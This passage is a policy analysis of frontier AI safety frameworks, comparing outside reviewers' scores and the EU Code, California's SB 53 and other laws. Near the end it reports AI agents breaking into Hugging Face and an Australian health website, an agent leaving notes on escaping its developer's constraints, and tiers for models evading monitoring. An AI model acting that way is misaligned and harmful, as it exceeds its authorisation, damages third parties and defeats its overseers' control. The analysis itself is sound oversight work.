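The Frontier Model Forum may also have influenced companies' practices before it published guidance on them. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, drew on interviews and workshops with safety experts from the member companies. Staff could have taken ideas from those meetings back to their companies long before the Forum published anything. An outsider comparing dates would then see that a practice came before the guidance, and could miss that the Forum's discussions had helped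 to spread it.

### Consensus before standards

The Forum's stated mandate is to "identify best practices and support standards development", and it has taken the two tasks in that order. It argues that the science is too young for fixed rules. In the July 2024 brief, it found little scientific consensus on how to evaluate particular dangers. Later that year, it called a shared understanding of what evaluations are for "a key first step". In a companion brief on biology, it aimed to "document and build a preliminary consensus". By April 2025, the Forum hoped that its reports would support efforts to develop standards for applying frameworks.

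Some developers write down their methods and scoring rules before a test so that they can't adjust them to suit the result. In its report on capability assessments, the Forum saw the benefit of this but thought it "may sometimes be undesirable", because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. Benchmarks also become useless once the best models score near the maximum. A standard that required particular tests could therefore force companies to keep running tests they knew were poor, but it could instead require them to publish their methods in advance and explain any later change.

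The Forum's method is also open to objection. If guidance depends on agreement among the members, the least willing member can determine how demanding it is, and the guidance may only list what they all already accept. The documents give this objection some support. In November 2024, the Forum found no broad consensus on any danger beyond CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and mentioned autonomous systems only as a possible addition. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the only members with published frameworks, all covered autonomy. Similarly, the core consensus in the biosafety brief covered only help to people with little skill, the one point all six members shared, although four of them had further thresholds, several of them for help to trained experts.

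The objection applies less to the technical reports, which also describe demanding practices that only some companies follow, such as large simulations and numerical estimates of remaining risk. A company that wants to improve can copy these practices, and a regulator could later require them. But the Forum says only that developers "may" follow them and often doesn't identify which developers do, so a member that follows none of them faces little pressure to start.

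Recording disagreement is still useful to anyone who has to write a standard, because it shows which questions the standard would have to settle. For biological weapons, the most important question is how much help counts as "significant". In May 2025, the Forum suggested only that a consensus on this "may be useful".

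## 2024 to 2026: how outside reviewers measured likeness and quality

The Forum seldom identifies which member follows which practice, but since 2024 several outside groups have compared the frameworks company by company. METR counts which elements each framework contains, which comes closest to measuring how alike the frameworks are. Two other groups assess quality. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management, scores how fully each framework meets a list of criteria. The Future of Life Institute convenes a panel of experts who grade companies on their safety work as a whole.

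### Nine elements in twelve frameworks

METR drew up its list of common elements in August 2024, when it had three policies to compare. By December 2025, it was checking twelve. All twelve describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and the timing of evaluations each appear in nine. Eight have a condition for halting development, and seven commit to eliciting models' full capabilities. Across these nine elements, the twelve policies include 89 of a possible 108 entries, or 82 per cent.

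METR names the companies under each element, so readers can work out a total for each company. The table also gives the dangers METR lists for each framework.

| Framework | Forum member | Elements | Missing elements | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Yes | 9 | None | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, automated AI research |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Yes | 9 | None | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
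| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Yes | 9 | None | CBRN weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine learning research, misalignment |
| Meta, first version | Yes | 9 | None | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Yes | 9 | None | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, advanced autonomy (including AI research) |
| G42 | No | 9 | None | Biological threats, offensive cybersecurity |
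| Amazon | Yes | 8 | Halting development | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, automated AI research |
| Magic | No | 7 | Halting deployment, elicitation | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, autonomous replication |
| xAI | No | 6 | Halting development, elicitation, timing | Malicious use (including CBRN and cyber weapons), loss of control |
| Naver | No | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, elicitation | Loss of control, misuse (for example biochemical weapons) |
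| NVIDIA | No | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, elicitation, timing | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale unlawful discrimination |
| Cohere | No | 4 | Thresholds, both halt conditions, elicitation, timing | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes, insecure code |

The frameworks overlap heavily on two dangers and much less on the rest. Eleven mention biological or biochemical weapons, and ten cover cyberattacks. Only six list automated AI research, and two list manipulation.

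Six frameworks contain all nine elements. The six Forum members average 8.8 elements, and the six other companies average 6.0. The largest difference is in elicitation, which all six members commit to, but only one of the other companies, G42, does.

This difference should not be credited to the Forum. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Forum issued its first guidance on what a framework should contain. The Forum also selects its members for their expertise and resources, and such companies can afford the staff to write a thorough framework without joining an industry body. G42 is not a member, and its framework has all nine elements.

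The list also favours the early frameworks. METR took its elements from what three policies had in common in 2024, so companies that wrote a different kind of document, such as Cohere, were bound to match fewer of them. A better test of the Forum's influence would compare each company's framework before and after it joined, but no member published one before joining.

A count of elements also does not measure their strength. Amazon and xAI both count as covering the security of model weights. Amazon spends almost three pages of its framework on the subject and names its encryption standards, while xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". METR itself warned that some policies differ substantially despite what they share.

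Several rows are also out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since issued new versions.

### SaferAI's proposed standard

SaferAI's standard for judging quality came from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, in which Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapted methods from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it striking that AI companies' policies generally did not refer to the existing risk management literature.

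Campos and colleagues' method starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the company commits not to exceed. Ideally, this combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The American aviation regulator, for example, accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Where severity is hard to express as a number, they would accept a described scenario with a probability, such as at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

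The company then chooses two kinds of measurable indicator. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they stop. When a model reaches a threshold on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a matching threshold on the control indicator. If they cannot, the company stops development until they can.

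Any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold) determine the third. In the earlier illustration, for example, the imagined model Alder would add 0.02 attacks a year if there were 50 would-be attackers a year and no safeguards. If a regulator tolerated only 0.001, or one additional attack in a thousand years, the safeguards would have to cut the risk to a twentieth by denying help to 95 of every 100 attackers. Safeguards that stopped only 90 would leave the risk at twice the tolerance, and the developer would have to hold Alder back.

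Campos and colleagues suggested structured surveys of experts to find a meaningful risk threshold. Participants might estimate which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by 10 percentage points. A test built from such tasks would have a clearer meaning than an ordinary benchmark. Most of this work could happen before training ends, so it would cause little delay.

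The proposal calls for regulators to set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation. Until they do, it recommends that companies state their own, because a company that doesn't still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders cannot see that level. It also calls for a named owner for each risk, board oversight, and an audit function independent enough to challenge management.

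### Scores on 65 criteria

SaferAI turned this proposal into 65 criteria and applied them to the same twelve companies. It published the results in December 2025 as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* and revised the paper in 2026. The figures here come from the revision.

Two researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion, and two more reviewed all 780 scores. A score of 0 means the framework does not mention the subject, 25 means partial coverage, 50 means moderate coverage, and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". The researchers ignored system cards and research papers, partly because some companies publish much more than others.

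Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42 with 24. Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. SaferAI gave equal weight to four areas:

| Area | Median | Highest-scoring company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating risks, through safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
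| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |

Scores differed widely between individual criteria within areas. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But nine scored zero for looking for dangers that nobody has identified yet, and the median for safeguards against loss of control was 6 per cent, because frameworks mostly describe these safeguards as subjects for research. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. None stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, so nobody could do the Alder calculation for any of them.

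For the last column of the table, SaferAI's study combined the highest scores any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched the best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. Sixteen of the 65 highest scores came from outside the five companies SaferAI considered the leaders in capability. G42 promises annual external audits, Naver plans evaluations every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and NVIDIA runs regular safety drills. SaferAI suggested that leading developers could learn from such companies, but also that a company with weaker models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because it is under less pressure to carry them out.

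The 54 per cent figure is also evidence about convergence, although SaferAI did not use it that way. If the twelve frameworks had the same content, combining them would not raise the score. The combination scores 20 points more than Anthropic's framework, which means that the companies are strong in different areas. Some of that gap may come from the method, since picking the highest of twelve scores also favours scores that were too generous.

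Comparing SaferAI's scores with METR's count shows that the presence of an element is weak evidence of its quality. The six companies with all nine elements scored between 18 per cent (Microsoft) and 34 per cent. METR found a schedule for evaluations in nine frameworks, but SaferAI gave seven of the twelve companies 10 per cent or less for how often they evaluate, so at least four of METR's nine scored that low. The Forum's members average 24 per cent and the others 14. This gap is no better evidence of the Forum's influence than the gap in elements. In governance, Google DeepMind (12 per cent) and Meta (15) scored below four companies outside the Forum: G42, NVIDIA, Naver and xAI.

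SaferAI also compared two companies' frameworks before and after revision. xAI often changed "would" in its February 2025 draft to "may" in its August version, and it dropped its commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, which version 3.0 replaced with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 also gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example for one threshold, and version 3.0 left out the number. SaferAI lowered the scores on the affected criteria. It acknowledged that such changes can reflect learning, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitments unless it publishes an explanation.

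### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks, including real-world harms, protection for whistleblowers and preparation for extreme risks. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies, each only in domains within their expertise. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they thought best. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

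| Company | Average score | Overall grade | Grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. A C+ corresponds to 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. The five companies with frameworks all did at least as well on them as they did overall, which suggests that their documents are somewhat better than the rest of their safety work. But publishing a framework does not by itself raise a company's grade much. xAI's grade for frameworks is only one step above those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no frameworks but got some credit for signing commitments and having safety teams.

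The panel's view of thresholds was much the same as SaferAI's. Few are quantitative, so the public cannot know what evidence would lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. The panel also criticised several companies for weakening their pledges to pause.

The reviewers found that almost no company has its safety evaluations independently reviewed. Some developers pay their outside testers, and companies disclose little about whether testers may publish what they find. Only OpenAI explained how its external tests relate to its own staff's use of a model. It said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, which is too late to prevent any harm the model might have done inside the company by then.

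The panel also objected to how companies assign decision-making authority. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against executives' wishes. Meta gives its board no power over deployment. xAI doesn't say who decides, which led one reviewer to call its thresholds "effectively non-binding". SaferAI had given OpenAI 90 per cent for having an advisory committee but only 50 per cent for that committee's ability to challenge management.

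### Who chose the criteria

None of these reviewers was a neutral outsider. METR proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023 and advised Anthropic on the first one, so its list of elements resembles its own idea of a good policy. SaferAI wrote the standard, chose the weights and gave the scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. A framework written with SaferAI's help is likely to include what SaferAI looks for, though this does not mean that G42's score is wrong.

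The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel decided the grades. The two sets of marks therefore confirm each other less than they seem to. The overall index also includes indicators that have little to do with how a company manages risk, such as whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still have an excellent framework. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) described the index as more useful for comparing how AI suppliers govern themselves than for ranking their products.

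The scores also depend on who reads the documents. SaferAI published ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). That month, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gave Meta 33 per cent for identifying risks, the highest of five companies, with Anthropic at 28 and OpenAI at 27. In SaferAI's later study, on matching criteria, Meta had 23 per cent, Anthropic 26 and OpenAI 32. All three were still using the same versions of their frameworks, so the change in order probably came from the scoring. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little, but the gap between Anthropic and Cohere is too large for scoring differences to explain.

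Some individual scores are hard to understand. SaferAI wrote that no company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, yet xAI's August 2025 framework requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. SaferAI may have classed this number as a measure of risk rather than of safeguards. SaferAI also gave xAI and OpenAI the same score, 50 per cent, for their policies on halting, although OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its Critical level and xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

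Reviewers can score the same company quite differently when they look at different evidence. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent in its study. AI Lab Watch also gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent, but gave Meta only 5 per cent. SaferAI explained that it rewarded explicit commitments, of which Meta had more, while other reviewers also counted safety research and reports on models. Both approaches are reasonable, but only SaferAI's score is specifically for the framework.

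A company may also fail to keep its commitments. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the report that would have contained them. Conversely, a company with careful practices but a short framework would score too low.

### Whether older industries' standards fit AI

Aviation regulators can set a numerical limit because engineers know how often parts fail. AI developers have no such records, and estimates like the one for Alder depend mostly on the number of attackers, which is unknown. If 500 people a year tried to misuse Alder instead of 50, its safeguards would have to stop 99.5 per cent of them instead of 95 per cent. A company that had to state a tolerance could choose whichever estimate its safeguards satisfied. The resulting figure would look more rigorous than a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" but would have no better basis.

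SaferAI conceded part of this. It called its standard aspirational and accepted that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that managing AI risk may require methods that do not exist yet. Its main argument for a demanding standard is that older industries improved by learning from accidents, while an AI accident could be too large or permanent to learn from. That is a good reason to plan ahead, but the data are still missing. Even so, outsiders can see and dispute the assumptions behind a stated estimate, which they cannot do with a vague phrase.

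The objection is much weaker for governance. Companies need no new science to set up a risk committee or appoint an internal auditor or an executive responsible for risk, and banks and nuclear operators have long had them. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, do not mention internal audit. The combined best practices score 75 per cent in governance and only 39 per cent in risk analysis, which fits SaferAI's suggestion that companies have failed to adopt known methods of governance and may lack methods to adopt for risk analysis. Amazon has established corporate governance, so it may have internal auditors whom its framework leaves out. If so, it could raise its score by describing what it already does.

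### How the companies answered

The companies have said little in public about the criteria. The winter 2025 edition of the index found that the practices of the eight companies it covered fell short of their promises, according to the institute's announcement, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Google DeepMind responded that it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", and xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The other six did not immediately respond. Neither reply addressed thresholds, audits or who has the authority to stop a release.

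Companies have been more willing to answer the institute's questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned it for the summer 2026 edition, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. The five that replied received the highest overall scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but replying also helps a company's score directly, because it gives the panel more evidence and counts as one of the 37 indicators.

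It is hard to tell whether any of this criticism has changed a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks in time for the summer 2026 edition, but the Future of Life Institute noted that legal deadlines were also approaching in the United States and the European Union.

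## July 2025 to November 2026: laws that require a published framework

The first of those legal deadlines was 2 August 2025, when the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI took effect. California's law followed on 1 January 2026. Under both, developers of the most capable models are expected to have a framework for severe risks, and they can decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

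### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". These are normally models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of computing work), according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, though the European Commission can add others of similar ability. The Act gives little detail about how to carry out these duties, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security, the first of which is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework.

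Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance. According to the European Commission's (2025) list of signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. So did Mistral, which had never published the framework it promised in Seoul. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

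A signatory's framework must contain:

- the points at which the company will run quick tests on a model, and why it chose them;
- its criteria for accepting a risk, and the safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
- an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead, and how;
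- who is responsible for managing each part of the work, and how the company updates the framework.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, in areas such as public health and fundamental rights. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft that had made testing for disinformation optional. In the final text, assessing the risk of harmful manipulation is compulsory.

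Measure 4.1 covers thresholds, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers. For each of the four risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation or safeguards that attackers later get around.

These rules govern the form of a threshold but not its level. Suppose the developer of Alder, the imagined model from earlier, signed the Code and set a tier at 25 extra successes per 100 novices. Alder's trial showed 20, but if the developer thought better elicitation might have added another 10, that margin would put Alder in the tier. Another signatory could set its tier at 50 and release the same model without further safeguards. It would have to justify that choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these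 rules, but the Code contains no number that would settle whether 50 is too high.

Defining tiers in advance only partly prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers advance definition critical for this purpose, but a signatory may still revise its framework at any time. It must record how and why, and give the new version to the regulator, the AI Office, within five business days of approving it.

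Measure 4.2 is stricter than most voluntary halt conditions. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and may have to restrict or recall the model. This rule applies to every covered model, whereas the Seoul promise applied only in extreme cases. But the company still judges whether the risks are acceptable by its own criteria. It must estimate each risk's probability and severity, though an entry such as "unlikely" and "high impact" is enough.

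The rules on outside testing give companies less discretion. A company must have independent evaluators test its model unless the model is as safe as one already assessed, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. "Independent" means not financially or managerially dependent on the company, so its employees don't qualify, although the Forum's guidance would accept them for some tests. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations.

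The AI Office receives the whole framework, as well as a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The public may see only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Under European law, the regulator therefore gets more information than outside reviewers such as SaferAI.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaching the Act rather than the Code, but a signatory that departs from the Code loses its simplest way of showing that it has complied with the Act.

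### California's SB 53

California was the first American state to pass a law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before the governor signed it, although it would have preferred a federal law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, internal governance, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

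The law requires a framework to cover these subjects but leaves nearly all the details to the developer. Thresholds can have several tiers but don't have to. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but the law doesn't require a minimum amount of outside testing. When a developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much third parties were involved in them.

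The definition of catastrophic risk is more exact. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

One exception in this definition bears on the dispute over baselines. The law excludes risks from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so a company cannot claim the exception by showing that a rival's chatbot gives similar answers.

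The law also makes a company liable for breaking its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This makes previously voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. Missing a promised monthly test breaks the law, while a company that promised tests only "as appropriate" probably would not break it by skipping a month. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

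### The two sets of duties compared

| | EU Code, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the company identifies | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, and loss of control, above a fixed level of harm |
| Thresholds | Measurable and based on capabilities; the company sets the level | The company sets both form and level |
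| Decision to go ahead | Only if the company judges the risk acceptable; covers development, release and use | The company describes how it reviews risks before release or extensive internal use |
| Outside assessment | Required, with two exceptions | The company describes its approach and reports how far outsiders took part |
| Incident reports | Within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
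| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation |

The gap between the maximum European and California penalties grows with a company's revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be about $600 million. Under California's law, maximum fines would reach that amount only after 600 separate violations.

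Incident reporting is the most precise part of both texts, but they define an incident differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. In California, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts as an incident only if someone is hurt or killed. The remaining California category that best fits the break-in is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cites reports of an agent that left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, which might qualify.

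OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring that models be monitored during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### New York, Illinois and Australia

New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that both laws, then still bills, applied only to large frontier developers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said it required developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

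Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits, which neither California nor the EU Code requires. The technology website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the state's House passed the bill unanimously in late May 2026. Three states have framework laws, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation from the American advocacy group ARI.

ARI distinguishes between auditing whether a developer follows its framework and auditing whether the framework is good enough. An audit of the first kind would have caught a company that skipped a promised test, but it would have found nothing wrong with the signatory that set its tier at 50 in 100 and released Alder. ARI would let only government judge whether a framework is good enough, because that judgement amounts to setting policy.

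Australia announced plans for its own law on 10 November 2026. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish frameworks and keep up with new standards. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, pointed out that the government had not yet published a draft bill or decided which companies the law would cover. The penalties would be "significant", but the government gave no figure.

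The plan came with a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider compulsory deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents. Another is to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. If the final law follows these recommendations, it will cover many events that cause less harm than California's definition usually requires.

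### Anthropic's and OpenAI's second documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It sets out capability tiers and explains how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

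Anthropic's new compliance framework would meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. Much of the compliance framework came from practices the company already followed.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It is both the company's framework under Californian law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI said its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The table compares the new document with version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

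| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Dangers with levels or tiers | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control (including self-improvement) |
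| Harmful manipulation | Removed in April 2025 | Covered, but without tiers |
| If the risk is too high | No release without sufficient safeguards, and a halt to development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified them | No release without further measures that sufficiently reduce the risk |
| If a rival has weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, on four conditions | No such clause |

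The second and third tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks closely follow the old High and Critical levels. The test for novices still uses its 2021 baseline. The legal document covers a broader range of subjects, and its definition of severe harm includes much smaller disasters.

Its treatment of the two added dangers is less developed. OpenAI describes three tiers for loss of control. At the second, a model can do an expert's sustained work and reliably avoid detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. At the third, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for self-improvement.

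Manipulation has a heading but no tiers, because OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release is the better response. The Code does not seem to allow this, since it lets companies use other criteria for some risks but not for the four it names, which include manipulation. The full version that the AI Office receives may have tiers, but outsiders cannot tell. They also cannot tell whether it commits OpenAI to outside testing, which the Code normally requires and which the published document says OpenAI "may" use.

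xAI kept to one document, whose new title, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, is close to the term in SB 53.

### A common minimum or a narrower promise

On one reading, law has turned voluntary promises into a common minimum. Anthropic argued that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when models become more capable or competition increases. The subjects that frameworks cover are good evidence for this reading. OpenAI brought manipulation back into a published framework a year after removing it from its other framework, and it defines CBRN and cyber risks in almost the same words as the Code. Any developer may also copy the template framework that METR (2025) published in August 2025, which draws mainly on the Code.

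But this minimum mostly sets out which subjects a framework must cover, which procedures developers must follow and which deadlines they must meet. ARI objects that state laws do not guarantee adequate frameworks and that developers can revise their commitments at will. The Code goes further by requiring measurable tiers, but two signatories can still reach opposite decisions about the same model.

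The other reading is that companies now put their binding commitments into a narrower document and are free to weaken the voluntary one. A dispute in February 2026 shows how this could matter. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 because the company had apparently not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework requires at High. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act alone for long periods. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous".

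The complaint depended on a specific promise in the Preparedness Framework. A similar complaint would now be harder to bring, because in May OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and that document commits the company only to "appropriate" safeguards against such risks. It also omits the requirement to halt development at the Critical level. After the Hugging Face attack, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to have met the criteria for that level in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, and asked whether OpenAI would put the matching safeguards in place before continuing.

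Two months after publishing the first version of its compliance framework, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Anthropic again described the policy as voluntary, and the new version changed its commitment to pause.

This does not prove that the laws caused any weakening, since companies also revised their voluntary frameworks before 2026. But the laws did give companies a reason to keep specific promises out of the document they can be penalized for violating. A company could reasonably respond that a legal document should contain only what it is certain it can do, and that a separate voluntary document leaves it free to aim higher. However, this means the promises in the voluntary document are not necessarily legally enforceable.

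The separation may be less complete than the companies suggest. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. The Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy fit that description, whatever the companies call them. The law also bans a company from making materially misleading statements about how it manages such risks, in the compliance document or elsewhere, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 raised possible breaches of consumer protection law, which might apply to a company that advertises safeguards it does not use.

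## February to December 2026: weakened pledges, crossed thresholds and rewritten frameworks

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the central pledge of its voluntary policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with published goals, regular risk reports, and a promise to delay that depends on what competitors are doing. In August, OpenAI found that one of its models might have reached the level at which its framework calls for a halt to development.

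### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

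The policy now has two sets of safeguards for each capability threshold. One is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other is what it believes every frontier developer should do. There are four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons;
- significant help for expert teams in making new weapons of this kind, far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19;
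- enough access and independence in sensitive settings for a model to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
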